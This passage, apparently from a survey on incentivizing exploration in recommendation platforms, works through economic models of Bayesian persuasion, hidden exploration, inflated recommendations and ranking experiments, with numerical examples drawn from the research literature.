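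Baek and colleagues prove that showing a single new product with the best proven ones is always optimal in their model. This is because the other products on the page do not change the expected number of users who leave without buying anything before the new product's first sale (two in the example). Proven products lengthen the trial only by adding users who buy something.

This depends on the formula for users' choices, which implies that an extra proven product takes users from the new product and from buying nothing in equal proportion. If the proven product is a close substitute for the new one, it may take users mainly from the new product, and the advantage of pairing them would shrink or disappear.

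With several new products, the platform must also decide how many to try at once. The more likely they are to outdo the proven products, the more of them it should try at once, but the right number does not depend on how readily users buy them before seeing a review. In an example by Baek and colleagues, a page has four places and the best proven products have weights of 9, 8, 7 and 6. Four new products each have a 10% chance of a weight of 10 and otherwise have a weight of 5. The best policy shows two new products at a time, alongside the proven products with weights of 9 and 8.

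Standard bandit algorithms can explore far too much or far too little. Suppose that each new product has a small chance q of being excellent and is otherwise worthless. An algorithm that scores products by an optimistic estimate may explore too much, filling the whole page with new products that hardly anybody buys. Thompson Sampling explores too little. It shows a given new product only about a fraction q of the time, and users then buy it with a probability of at most q. If q is 1%, only about one in several thousand users buys a new product. As q shrinks, the losses of both algorithms grow without limit, while those of the best policy do not.

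Baek and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a platform wants to explore. They assume an endless stream of users who all count equally, so any product that might earn a place on the page is worth trying. In the two-place example, the platform needs about 24 more users after the trial to recover the quarter of a sale it lost during the trial. A manager who has to meet a sales target before those users arrive would not show the new product, even though later users would benefit. A platform that pursues short-term revenue therefore explores too little, and this result depends on how far ahead the platform is assumed to look.

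### Experiments with rankings

A search platform can explore by changing the order of its results. In *Dual Learning* (Janssen and Mauring, 2025), users inspect products one at a time, at a small cost per inspection, until they find one good enough to buy. The platform sees what they inspect and buy, but not how much they like it. It aims to make the product in the top position as good as possible in the long run.

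Suppose that all users have the same tastes, that products' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each inspection costs 0.05. A user who expects the next product to be a random one accepts anything worth at least 0.68, because above that level another inspection costs more than the average gain from it. If the platform then ranks her purchase first for everyone else, they all buy it too. The platform knows that the product is worth at least 0.68 and never learns more.

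By hiding earlier purchases for a while, the platform can make later users pickier.

1. It shows a first group of users the products in random order, and they accept anything worth at least 0.68.
2. It shows a second group the products that the first group bought. These users know that the next product on the list is also worth at least 0.68, so they hold out for about 0.82.
3. It shows each later group products that earlier users bought and nobody has rejected. Users' standards rise until they accept only products worth about 0.90 or more.

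The process cannot go beyond 0.90. A user who has found a product worth 0.90, and knows that the next one is at least as good, gains only 0.05 on average by inspecting it, which equals the inspection cost. She buys the first product without inspecting the next one, so the platform learns nothing more about the next one.

Every user in the first group except the first has an expected payoff about 0.11 lower than if they had seen the previous purchase at the top. Once the process is complete, every later user gains about 0.11 compared with what they would get on a platform that never experimented. If tastes differ, users search more on their own and the platform can learn more. When tastes differ enough, the platform can find products whose common appeal is almost the highest possible.

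A monopoly platform in this model experiments freely because its goal depends only on the long run and is unaffected by the losses of any finite number of early users. If the total number of users is limited, the platform may explore more than a planner would, because the planner counts those losses.

Competition reverses this if users know how each platform ranks products but not how many people have used each platform. Users then avoid the platform that experiments more, and Janssen and Mauring prove that both platforms stop experimenting. The same mechanism operates in the model of Mansour and colleagues, where users also do not know market shares.

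If users know market shares, they prefer the larger platform because it has more data and can give better recommendations. That platform can then experiment a little without driving anyone away, and in the long run it learns as much as a monopoly. It also becomes a monopoly, because everybody uses it. An established platform with an inspection cost of 0.1 could keep its users even if a newcomer had a better website with an inspection cost of 0.03. In the simplest version of the model, the newcomer would need an inspection cost below 0.02 to attract them.

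To weaken this advantage, the EU's Digital Markets Act requires dominant search engines to share search data with rivals. Janssen and Mauring argue that these data are useful only if they include the ranking each user saw, because a rival can learn little from a purchase without knowing what else the user could easily have inspected. Even then, people may stay with the larger platform if they believe it is still slightly better.

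### Recommending products to users they do not suit

A platform may also recommend an option that it knows is bad for a user. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows when this is profitable. In its model, a firm sells one product at the same price to two kinds of users. Suppose flexible users value the product at 90. Picky users value it at 110 if it suits them and at 30 if it does not, and each case is equally likely. The firm knows which picky users the product suits, but those users do not know whether it suits them. Each unit costs 75 to supply, so selling one to a user who values it at 30 wastes 45.

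If the firm charges 90 and recommends the product only to picky users whom it suits, each of them gains 20. The firm can capture that gain by also recommending the product to a third of the picky users whom it does not suit. A picky user who gets a recommendation then has a 75% chance of a good match, so the product is worth 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 30 = 90 to her on average, just enough for her to buy it. For every three users who gain 20, one loses 60, and the firm earns 15 on the extra sale.

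The firm's main alternative to inflating its recommendations is to give honest ones and charge 110 for the product in the channel where it gives them. Flexible users would not pay that, so the firm sends them to a less convenient channel without recommendations, such as its own website. If each user would pay 10 to avoid that inconvenience, the firm prefers to inflate its recommendations when fewer than about 57% of users are picky.

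A ban on inflated recommendations can make matters worse when one company gives the recommendations and another sets the price. Suppose that 40% of users are picky and a platform recommends the product in return for a share of the seller's profit.

- In the best possible outcome, total welfare (users' gains plus profits) is 16 per user.
- Without regulation, the platform inflates its recommendations and welfare is 13.
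- Under the ban, welfare falls to 10. To keep the price at 90 and all sales on the platform, the platform would have to leave the seller 60% of the profit, and would keep only 4.8 per user. It earns 7 by taking all the profit from picky users who pay 110, while flexible users put up with the seller's website.

With these numbers, the ban achieves the best possible outcome if fewer than about 35% of users are picky, makes the outcome worse between 35% and 57%, and makes no difference above that. When the ban does harm, it harms only profits. Users as a group never lose from it in this model, because without it the price already offsets everything they gain on average. A regulator who cares only about consumers would therefore have no reason to avoid the ban. Peitz and Sobolev also show that a regulator could always achieve the best outcome with a more elaborate rule that allows informative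 recommendations only at a set price.

A benevolent platform may also over-recommend an option, but it does so to collect outcomes for later users. Here the firm already knows whom the product suits, so the extra purchases lead users to the wrong options without producing any useful information. The result depends on the firm having to charge all users the same price. If it could charge flexible users 90 and well-matched picky users 110, it would have no reason to inflate its recommendations.

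### Keeping users unsure of their own tastes

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, consider a user who returns many times and does not fully know what she likes. Each time, a provider chooses a bundle of goods for her, such as a playlist. She notices how much she enjoys the bundle as a whole and estimates each good's contribution by fitting a linear regression to all her past experiences.

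A consumer does not necessarily learn more from more experience. Suppose she thinks good A is worth 7 and good B is worth 3, when both are worth 5. If she always gets them together, she expects 10 and receives 10 on average, so she has no reason to change her estimates. She would discover her mistake if she got either good on its own. A provider who knows her mistakes can therefore keep selling to her without correcting them. It can also make them worse by offering other bundles. If an underrated good makes a bundle better than she expected, she may give part of the credit to a good she already overrates.

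A provider that does not know a user's errors can still slow her learning by repeating familiar combinations. Suppose that a listener has heard songs A and B together nine times and each of them alone once. Hearing them together again does not improve her estimate of how much more she likes one than the other, but hearing A alone once more cuts the variance of that estimate by about a third. Della Lena and colleagues prove that learning slows the most when the provider bundles goods that are already popular and often appear together, and speeds up when bundles break up the usual combinations.

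The provider in this model may thus offer plenty of variety but explore the wrong bundles. The result depends on the user learning only from bundles that the provider chooses. A listener who can play a song by itself, or hear it on another service, is much harder to keep uninformed. Confusion also doesn't always raise profits. When Della Lena and colleagues apply the model to a monopolist, mistaken tastes can lower both profits and consumers' gains, because they lead the firm to make the wrong products.

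Della Lena and colleagues suggest that their model could explain *popularity bias*, the tendency of recommendation algorithms to show popular items too often. But a greedy algorithm would also keep showing popular items, because they look best on the data so far. Popularity bias alone is therefore weak evidence that a platform wants to keep its users from learning what they like.

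## The best recommendations when one trial reveals an option's value

Even if a platform can't pay its users or choose for them, it knows what earlier users found and they don't. In the running example, it gets no extra exploration if it recommends option 2 every time, or only after a bad outcome. It gets more exploration if it recommends option 2 after bad outcomes and some others, without telling user 2 which outcome occurred.

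### Persuading user 2

Recall that option 1 is worth 0.2 with probability 1/3 and 0.8 otherwise, and that option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Only the platform sees what user 1 gets from option 1. Suppose the platform commits to the following rule for user 2:

- After a 0.2, it always recommends option 2.
- After a 0.8, it recommends option 2 with probability x, and otherwise recommends option 1.

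User 2 knows the rule but not the outcome. If the platform tells her to take option 2, she has to weigh two possibilities.

- User 1 may have found a 0.2, in which case switching to option 2 helps her. This contributes 1/3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.1 to her expected payoff.
- User 1 may have found a 0.8, in which case she is exploring for the benefit of others. This costs her 2/3 × x × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.2x.

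Complying is optimal for her as long as x is at most 1/2. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, so the platform can set x just below 1/2 to make complying strictly better. The probability that she tries option 2 is then close to 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, compared with 1/3 under full transparency.

She knows that about half of all recommendations to take option 2 are against her interest, so the platform has not tricked her. She follows them because the other half help her slightly more than these hurt her. If the platform also told her what user 1 found, she would refuse option 2 in exactly the cases where the platform wants her to explore.

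Economists call this technique *Bayesian persuasion*. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) describes it as a model of how an informed sender can strategically disclose information to influence decision makers, and credits it to a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow. The doubtful message about a popular restaurant in Koh and Li's policy works the same way. The technique is weaker when people have other sources of information, which the sender often cannot see or control. If user 2 hears from a friend that option 1 was worth 0.8, no recommendation will get her to try option 2.

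### User 3 finishes the job

The platform can ask more of user 3, because by then it may have discovered that option 2 is excellent. The table is for x = 1/2 and a platform that wants user 3 to explore whenever user 2 did not.

| What the platform knows | Probability | Recommendation to user 3 | Her gain from taking option 2 instead of option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 is worth 0.2, option 2 is worth 1 | 1/6 | Option 2 | 0.8 |
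| Option 1 is worth 0.8, option 2 is worth 1 | 1/6 | Option 2 | 0.2 |
| Option 1 is worth 0.8, nobody has tried option 2 | 1/3 | Option 2 | −0.3 |
| Option 2 is worth 0 | 1/3 | Option 1 | |

The successes that user 2 has already discovered add 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2, or about 0.167, to user 3's expected gain from following a recommendation to take option 2. Exploring reduces that gain by 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1. The net gain is positive, so she complies, and the platform sends everyone from user 4 onwards to the better option.

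Under the best recommendations, total regret is about 0.53 regardless of how many users arrive. It is 0.5 under a planner who takes over at user 2, and about 67 for a thousand users under full transparency. The recommendations therefore remove nearly all of the loss from self-interest without paying users.

Users 2 and 3 do worse under this policy than under transparency. User 2 expects 0.6 instead of 0.7, and user 3 expects 0.67 instead of 0.73. Each later user gains about 0.067, so the policy raises the total payoff if there are at least six users.

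### The best policy for two options

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, worked out the best policy when each option's value can fall anywhere in a continuous range. One of their motivating examples is the navigation app Waze, whose president and cofounder acknowledged that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route.

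The running example uses their model, so user 1 again takes option 1. Once somebody has tried option 2, the platform recommends whichever option proved better. The platform therefore only has to decide who tries option 2 first, given what user 1 found.

Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy uses a series of rising thresholds (z₂, z₃, z₄, …). The lower option 1's value, the sooner somebody tries option 2. User 2 explores by trying option 2 if option 1's value is at most z₂. User 3 explores if it lies between z₂ and z₃, user 4 if it lies between z₃ and z₄, and so on.

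The best policy has users explore option 2 earliest when option 1's value is low, for two reasons. If option 2 has a prior mean of 0, choosing it over option 1 means an expected loss of 0.5 when option 1 is worth 0.5 and 4 when option 1 is worth 4. A user who will accept only a limited expected loss can therefore explore in more cases if option 1's value is low in those cases. Finding that option 2 is good also helps later users more when option 1 is bad. These larger gains make later recommendations more attractive, so the platform can ask later users to explore more.

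Each threshold follows from a user's indifference. Write m₂ for option 2's prior mean. User 2 complies as long as option 1's value, averaged over the cases in which she gets the recommendation, is no higher than m₂. So z₂ is the point at which

E[ v(1) | v(1) ≤ z₂ ] = m₂.

For each later user t, the platform sets z_t so that her gain from earlier discoveries equals her loss from exploring:

P(v(1) ≤ z_{t−1} and v(2) > v(1)) × (average of v(2) − v(1) in those cases)
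= P(z_{t−1} < v(1) ≤ z_t) × (average of v(1) − m₂ in those cases).

The left-hand side is fixed by the time user t arrives, and the platform raises z_t until the two sides are equal. It has no reason to stop earlier while exploration is still worthwhile, because postponing a trial would deny one more user the chance to benefit from its result.

### A worked example

Kremer and colleagues illustrate the policy with an example in which option 1's value is uniform between −1 and 5 and option 2's is uniform between −5 and 5, so the prior means are 2 and 0. Under full transparency, user 2 tries option 2 only if option 1 turns out to be worth less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody ever tries option 2.

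With recommendations, z₂ is 1, because values between −1 and 1 average 0. For these distributions, the indifference condition for later users simplifies to

z_t² = z_{t−1}² + (216 − (5 − z_{t−1})³) / 30,

which gives the following thresholds if the number of users is unlimited.

| User | Explores if option 1 is worth | Probability that this user explores | Probability that somebody has tried option 2 by then |
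|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 24% | 58% |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 18% | 76% |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 15% | 91% |
| 6 | more than 4.45 | 9% | 100% |

The paper gives a threshold of 3.23 for user 3 and has user 4 explore in all the remaining cases. But its calculation leaves out the 50% chance that option 2 disappointed user 2, so it overstates how much user 3 gains from a recommendation. The corrected policy needs two more users to finish exploring, but the paper's general result is unaffected.

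With a limited number of users, the platform leaves option 2 untried if option 1 is nearly as good as option 2 could be. For a thousand users, the cut-off for option 1's value in this example is about 4.69. Above that, the later users' expected gains would not make up for user 6's expected loss.

### Why the loss per user vanishes

Only a fixed number of users might have to explore, however many arrive. This follows from comparing the total expected loss from exploration with the loss each user is willing to accept.

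1. User 2's gains and losses cancel out. The expected losses of all later explorers add up to the difference between the prior means, which is 2 in the example.
2. User 3 will accept an expected loss equal to her gain from user 2's discoveries, which is 0.42.
3. Later users will accept at least as much, because the platform has had more chances to discover that option 2 is better. The figures are 0.55 for user 4, 0.59 for user 5 and 0.60 for user 6.
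4. Users 3 to 5 together cover 1.57 of the 2, and user 6 can cover the remaining 0.43.

Every user after user 2 covers at least a fixed amount of the cost, so together they cover all of it after a finite number of steps. That number depends on the priors but not on the number of users, T. The total loss compared with a planner therefore stays bounded, and the average loss per user shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

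This result requires that option 1 might turn out to be worth less than option 2's prior mean, because the platform can hide requests to explore only among recommendations of option 2 that users would want to follow anyway. Suppose the worst possible value of option 1 in the running example were 0.55 instead of 0.2. User 2 would then know that option 1 was the better choice for her, whatever user 1 had found. She would see any recommendation of option 2 as a request to explore and would refuse. User 3 would know this and refuse too, as would everyone after her.

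### Users who do not know their place in line

Kremer and colleagues first assume that each user knows exactly how many came before her. They then consider drivers who know only whether they are setting out before, during or after rush hour. Within each group, it is best for only the first user to explore. The system recommends option 2 to the others only if it has proved better. Since nobody knows whether she is first, the recommendation looks attractive to everyone in the group.

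In the running example, the platform can have user 2 try option 2 every time if users 2 and 3 cannot tell which of them comes first. Compared with taking option 1, following the recommendation to try option 2 lowers user 2's expected payoff by 0.1 but raises user 3's by 0.2. A user who thinks both positions are equally likely therefore follows it, and the platform does as well as a planner who makes the choices from user 2 onward.

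The less users know about their place in line, the closer the platform can get to the planner's outcome, and it can match that outcome if they know nothing. This gives users a reason to find out their place, and Kremer and colleagues suggest that a platform worried about this wasted effort might use the policy for users who know their exact place. *Crowdsourcing Exploration* (Papanastasiou, Bimpikis and Savva, 2018) proves in a related model that if users who know their place would follow a policy's recommendations, users with any other beliefs about their place will too.

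### More than two options

With three or more options, the platform has to decide which option to explore next as well as which user should explore it. Cohen and Mansour (2018), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, solve this problem when option 1 is worth −1, 0 or 1 and every other option is worth −1 or 1. The difficult case is when option 1 is worth 0 and all the others have negative prior means, because users would then prefer option 1.

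Suppose option 1's three values are equally likely, option 2 has a 20% chance of being worth 1, and option 3 has a 10% chance of being worth 1. User 2 will follow a recommendation to take option 2 because option 1 may have been worth −1. By the same reasoning as in the running example, the platform can send her to option 2 in two-thirds of the cases where option 1 is worth 0. User 3 can explore option 2 in the other third.

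If option 2 turns out to be worth −1, somebody has to try option 3. The largest shares that users will accept are 25% for user 3, 28% for user 4 and 32% for user 5, which leaves 15% for user 6.

In Cohen and Mansour's method, the platform draws a single random number between 0 and 1 at the start and uses it to pick the explorers for both options, so that it never picks user 3 for both. With a separate draw for each option, that would happen one time in twelve, and she can only try one.

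| Random number | Explores option 2 | Explores option 3, if needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | User 2 | User 3 |
| 0.25 to 0.53 | User 2 | User 4 |
| 0.53 to 0.67 | User 2 | User 5 |
| 0.67 to 0.85 | User 3 | User 5 |
| 0.85 to 1 | User 3 | User 6 |

Each user still explores each option with the right probability, but nobody has to explore two options, and somebody always tries option 2 before anybody tries option 3. Cohen and Mansour prove that this works for any number of options. The platform explores them in order of their prior means. No other incentive-compatible policy finishes exploring sooner, and with enough users, none achieves a higher total payoff.

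The result also extends to an option 1 with any value between −1 and 1. The other options still have only two possible values, which simplifies the problem a great deal because the search can stop at the first success. If one of these options could turn out to be only fairly good, the platform would also have to decide whether to keep looking.

### A new product and slow news

One trial often reveals little about an option's value. *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) studies a platform that learns gradually about one new product, such as a song. A good song is worth 1 to a listener and a bad one 0. Listening costs c, in time or money. The initial probability p₀ that the song is good is below c, so nobody would listen without a recommendation.

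If a song is good, the platform may receive conclusive proof of this at any moment. Proof is likely to arrive sooner when more people listen, but it can arrive even when nobody does, because the platform also does some research of its own. A bad song never produces such proof, so the platform's estimate p of the chance that the song is good keeps falling as long as no proof arrives.

Once the platform has proof that the song is good, it recommends the song to everybody. Before that, it can recommend the song to a random share of users, a practice Che and Hörner call "spam". A user who gets a recommendation cannot tell whether the platform has proof.

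In the main illustration, where c is 2/3 and p₀ is 1/2, a platform without proof would at some point put the chance of a good song at 40%.

1. By then, the probability that proof has arrived is 1/6, because 1/6 × 100% + 5/6 × 40% gives the original 50%.
2. If there is proof, a user gains 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 by listening. This contributes 1/6 × 1/3, or about 0.056, to her expected payoff.
3. If there is no proof and the platform recommends the song to a share α of users, she loses 2/3 − 0.4 = 0.267 by listening. This contributes a loss of 5/6 × α × 0.267, or 0.222α.
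4. The platform can therefore recommend the song to at most a quarter of users.

In general, the largest share is

(1 − c)(p₀ − p) / ((1 − p₀)(c − p)).

This share is zero at the launch, when p still equals p₀, because proof cannot have arrived yet and everybody would know that a recommendation was unwarranted. The share then rises as it becomes more plausible that the platform has proof. In the illustration, it reaches about 31% when p has fallen to 0.35. At that point the song is so unlikely to be good that further trials aren't worthwhile, and the platform stops recommending it unless it later gets proof from its own research.

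A planner would have everybody listen from the start and would stop at the same estimate. So if no proof arrives, the platform explores just as much in total as the planner would, but in the illustration it takes about three times as long. Adding more users doesn't remove this delay.

The platform needs its own research because otherwise it could have no proof of a song's value before the first user listened. No recommendation would then be credible, so nobody would listen. Che and Hörner give the example of the music service Pandora, which hires musicologists to classify songs by about 450 attributes. Such research informs the platform directly and also makes users more willing to explore. The users' trials then make later recommendations more credible.

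### When over-recommending has to change or stop

The policy relies on each user seeing only her own recommendation. If users can see that the platform recommended the song to only a quarter of its audience, they know it has no proof. Sites with public ratings therefore need a different approach. A campaign with a predictable starting date would fail, because proof is very unlikely to arrive at exactly that moment. Che and Hörner show that the platform should start the campaign at a random time and then recommend the song to everybody until its estimate of the song's value falls too low. Exploration is slower on average than with private recommendations, and users are worse off.

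If some users follow any recommendation without asking why they got it, the platform does best to recommend the product to everybody at launch. Sceptical users ignore the advice, but the trusting ones produce the information that later makes recommendations credible. If the trusting users are few enough, the platform eventually switches to recommending the product to fewer people, so that sceptical users will follow the advice too.

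The timing also changes if a product's quality becomes known faster when it is bad than when it is good. The absence of news then raises the platform's estimate of the product. If that estimate starts low, the platform recommends the product to nobody for a while, and starts over-recommending it only after the estimate has risen.

The platform faces a more serious problem if it doesn't know how much trying the product would cost each user. Che and Hörner report that if these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best policy is full transparency, with no over-recommending. Unwarranted recommendations make every recommendation less persuasive, so users with high costs may turn down a product that the platform knows is good. In *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, a talk on an earlier version of the work, Hörner adds that transparency may also become optimal if users can choose when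 to get their recommendation.

### How more accurate information can hurt users

Papanastasiou and colleagues use a model in which each visit to a service provider is either a success or a failure, so even many visits leave some doubt about the provider's quality. The platform gives each user's payoff slightly less weight than the previous user's. Users do better if the platform publishes all of its information than if it publishes none, but they may do better still if it publishes only some.

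In one of their examples, provider B is known to satisfy 27% of its customers, while provider A is new and equally likely to satisfy any share. If users see every outcome, they try A first but give up on it if it fails the first two, because its estimated success rate is then 25%. A planner who gives each user 90% of the previous user's weight would keep trying A even after three failures, because there is still a 28% chance that A is better than B.

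Suppose the platform has persuaded the first three users to try A. User 4 could then face any of four equally likely records.

| A's record after three visits | A's estimated success rate | What user 4 would choose if she saw the record | What the planner would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes | 80% | A | A |
| 2 successes | 60% | A | A |
| 1 success | 40% | A | A |
| No successes | 20% | B | A |

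The platform can give the same message, such as a one-star rating, after one success as after none. A user who sees one star estimates A's success rate at 30%, the average of 40% and 20%, and chooses A. If the platform made its ratings more accurate by giving these two records different ratings, user 4 would not choose A after three failures. No later user would have a reason to go back to it, and total consumer surplus would fall.

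If only A's quality is unknown, the platform can match the planner in this way whenever A looks better than B at the start. If A looks slightly worse but the planner would still try it, no message helps, because the platform has no information to give user 1.

When the quality of both providers is unknown, the platform usually can't match the planner. Suppose A starts with the equivalent of ten successes and two failures, and B with two of each. If A then fails its first four customers and the platform is patient enough, a planner would try B. But A's estimated success rate is still 10/16, or 62.5%, compared with 50% for B. User 5 knows that no record could make B the better choice for her, so she would refuse a recommendation to try it. Kremer and colleagues found the same limit.

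### A linear program and a shortcut

Papanastasiou and colleagues show that the best policy for two unknown providers solves a *linear program*, a problem in which both the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. For each possible record s and each provider a, the unknown w(s, a) is the discounted probability that the record will be s and the platform will recommend a. Writing r(s, a) for the expected payoff from provider a given record s, the platform chooses the w's to maximize

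the sum of w(s, a) × r(s, a) over all records and providers,

subject to these constraints:

- For each user t, the sum of w(s, B) × (r(s, B) − r(s, A)), over all the records she might face, is at least zero. This is the condition for her to follow a recommendation to choose B.
- The w's are consistent with how each success or failure changes the record.
- No w is negative.

The condition for recommendations of B also covers recommendations of A, the provider that looks better at the start. If a recommendation of B makes B look at least as good as A, a recommendation of A must leave A looking at least as good as B, because the user's estimates in the two cases must average out to the original estimates.

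For a fixed number of users, the best policy needs to randomize in at most as many records as there are users, and it recommends one provider in all the others. But the program becomes very large as the number of users grows, so Papanastasiou and colleagues propose a shortcut based on the *Gittins index*, a score that reflects both the payoff a provider is expected to give now and the value of what another visit might reveal. A planner does best by always choosing the provider with the higher index. For each of the first 50 users, the shortcut maximizes the expected index of the recommended provider while ensuring that the user will comply. After that, the platform publishes everything.

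They simulated this policy, giving each user 99% of the previous user's weight. The table shows each policy's gain from learning as a percentage of the planner's, where 0% means that users did no better than with no information.

| A's starting record (successes, failures) | B's starting record | Full transparency | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 | 1, 1 | 47% | 96% |
| 12, 6 | 1, 1 | 19% | 85% |
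| 18, 9 | 1, 1 | 6% | 84% |
| 6, 6 | 3, 6 | 51% | 96% |

In the first three rows, A's estimated success rate stays at 67%, but users are increasingly sure of it, and under transparency they become less and less likely to try B. The shortcut still captures most of the gain. But these percentages don't show how much users gain overall, because the total value of learning may be small when A is already reliable and probably good.

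### Different advice for different kinds of evidence

The three models lead to different advice, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much a trial reveals.

| Model | What a trial reveals | Who explores | Loss compared with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer and colleagues | The option's exact value | One early user, who comes later the better option 1 is | Bounded in total, so the loss per user disappears |
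| Che and Hörner | Occasionally, proof that a good product is good | A growing random share of users, until the platform gives up | A delay that remains however many users there are |
| Papanastasiou and colleagues | One success or failure | Users whose message covers both better and worse records | Sometimes none if only one provider is unknown, but usually some if both are |

A navigation app that can measure a road's delay from a single trip is close to the case Kremer and colleagues describe. It needs to send only a few drivers down an untested road, and should do so sooner when the usual road is slow. A music service that seldom gets feedback from listeners has more reason to start with a small share of its audience and expand gradually. A review site whose ratings build up one visit at a time could use broader rating categories.

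All three models also assume that the platform aims to do what is best for its users. Kremer and colleagues argue that TripAdvisor comes close to this because its advertising revenue depends on attracting many visitors. But a platform that earned a commission on option 2 could use the same persuasion to get user 2 to try it when neither she nor later users would benefit.

Finally, these policies leave explorers close to indifferent, so small disagreements about the prior can make the policies fail. Suppose the platform in the running example recommends option 2 after 49% of good outcomes, but user 2 thinks the chance of a bad outcome is 30% instead of a third. She expects to gain 0.09 and lose 0.103 by following the recommendation, so she refuses. To persuade her, the platform would have to lower that share to just under 43%.

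## Recommendation algorithms for noisy outcomes and many options

A good restaurant can serve a bad dinner. When outcomes are noisy in this way, the platform has to keep testing both options, and each test needs a user willing to carry it out. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) showed how to turn almost any bandit algorithm into one whose recommendations users will follow.

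Their technique is *hidden exploration*, which mixes a few exploratory recommendations among many that are best for the user. Slivkins gives this version for two options:

1. The platform recommends option 1, which looks better at the start, to the first N₀ users. They would have taken it anyway.
2. For each later user, the platform explores with a small probability ε. It asks a bandit algorithm which option to try, recommends that option, and reports the outcome back to the algorithm.
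3. Otherwise, it exploits. It recommends the option with the higher expected value, given the first N₀ outcomes and everything it has learned from exploring.

Each user sees only the name of the recommended option. Like user 2 in the running example, she follows a recommendation of option 2 if it is likely enough to reflect bad outcomes for option 1, so ε must be small.

### How much exploration users accept

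Let G be the expected value of option 2 minus that of option 1, given the platform's data. Write D for the difference between the prior means, which is 0.1 in the running example. Write g for the expected gain from being able to switch to option 2 when it looks better:

g = E[ G, counted as zero whenever G is negative ].

In the running example, g is 0.1, the average gain from switching to option 2 after a 0.2.

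The limit on ε comes from adding up what a recommendation of option 2 is worth to the user.

1. The platform exploits with probability 1 − ε, and recommends option 2 only when it looks better. This contributes (1 − ε) × g.
2. When the platform explores, the worst case for the user is a bandit algorithm that picks option 2 exactly when it looks worse. The average of G over all cases is −D, so the cases where option 2 looks worse must add up to −(g + D). Exploration therefore contributes at least −ε × (g + D).
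3. The total is positive if ε < g/(2g + D).
4. All values lie between 0 and 1, so 2g + D is at most 3. It is therefore always enough that ε < g/3.

If the bandit algorithm always picks option 2, exploration also helps the user when option 2 looks better. She then loses only ε × D on average from exploration, and the limit rises to g/(g + D).

| What the platform knows about its exploration | Limit on ε | Running example |
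|---|---|---|
| Exploring always means option 2 | g/(g + D) | 1/2 |
| Exploring may mean either option | g/(2g + D) | 1/3 |
| The same, with the simpler general bound | g/3 | 1/30 |

The limit of 1/2 matches the one found earlier for persuading user 2, because the two policies are identical. Allowing any bandit algorithm lowers the limit to 1/3. The much larger drop to 1/30 comes only from replacing 2g + D, which is 0.3 here, with 3. A platform that used the general bound would explore far less than its users would accept.

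Noise lowers the limit because it makes the platform's advice less valuable. Suppose each visit to option 1 succeeds with probability 0.2 or 0.8. After one failure, the estimate for option 1 falls only to 0.4, so g is 0.04 and the platform can send at most 29% of users to explore option 2. The limit is 41% after three initial samples and 49% after ten, and it approaches 50% as the number of samples grows.

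The platform only has to check the condition for the first user after the initial samples. More data cannot reduce g, because the platform could ignore them, so an ε that is safe for that user is safe for later users too.

### What the method achieves

Slivkins proves that, averaged over the prior,

regret ≤ N₀ + (1/ε) × (regret of the bandit algorithm over the users who explore).

This holds because users who get the option that looks best do at least as well, on average, as those who explore at the same time. About εT users explore. If the bandit algorithm's regret is of order √T, total regret is of order √(T/ε). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 5,500 with a million users and an ε of 1/30, compared with 1,000 for a platform that could choose for its users.

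Kremer and colleagues also proposed a method for noisy outcomes, but Mansour and colleagues note that its regret is of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million users. It fixes the amount of exploration in advance, so it keeps testing an option long after the results are clear. Hidden exploration can instead use a bandit algorithm that stops testing early. A variant that needs only limited knowledge of the prior keeps regret at order √T, plus a constant that depends on the prior, for every possible pair of values.

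Users are just as willing to follow the recommendations whatever the platform is exploring for. Mansour and colleagues point out that a regulator could use the method to identify the worst options and ban them, and that a vendor could use it to favour more expensive products. In expectation, each user would still do at least as well by following the advice as by ignoring it, but later users might gain nothing from the exploration.

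Mansour and colleagues also suggest medical trials as an application, since patients are often reluctant to enrol. Trials usually keep interim results secret already, to avoid biasing doctors and patients. But Mansour and colleagues call the idea highly idealized, and it would require patients to reason about the trial's algorithm as users do here.

### When no user will ever try option 2

Hidden exploration needs some chance that option 2 will come to look better. Formally, there must be a number n such that

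P( E[ v(2) − v(1) | n outcomes of option 1 ] > 0 ) > 0.

If the two values are independent, this condition means that option 1 might be worth less than option 2's prior mean, which is also the condition in the model of Kremer and colleagues. If the values are related, the condition can fail even when option 1 might be terrible. Suppose a restaurant opens a second branch with the same kitchen. However good the kitchen is, the new location is equally likely to make a visit 0.1 better or 0.2 worse. A bad meal at the first branch lowers the estimate for both branches equally, so the second always looks worse by 0.05.

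No other method can succeed when this condition fails, assuming that indifferent users take option 1. Slivkins proves this one user at a time.

1. User 1 takes option 1.
2. Suppose that nobody among the first t users has taken option 2. All the platform's data are then outcomes of option 1.
3. None of these data could make option 2 look better. A recommendation of option 2 tells user t + 1 only that the data fall in some range, and option 2 looks no better on average over that range.
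4. She therefore takes option 1, and the argument repeats for the next user.

With more than two options, a user follows a recommendation only if they prefer the recommended option to each of the others. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) proves that if values are independent, and excluding a few degenerate priors, some policy can get users to try option i exactly when every other option has some chance of being worth less than option i's prior mean. A platform can drop the options that fail this test and run the same algorithms on the rest.

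### The price of incentives

The *price of incentives* is the performance a platform loses because it has to persuade its users. Under hidden exploration, it multiplies regret by a factor that can be very large.

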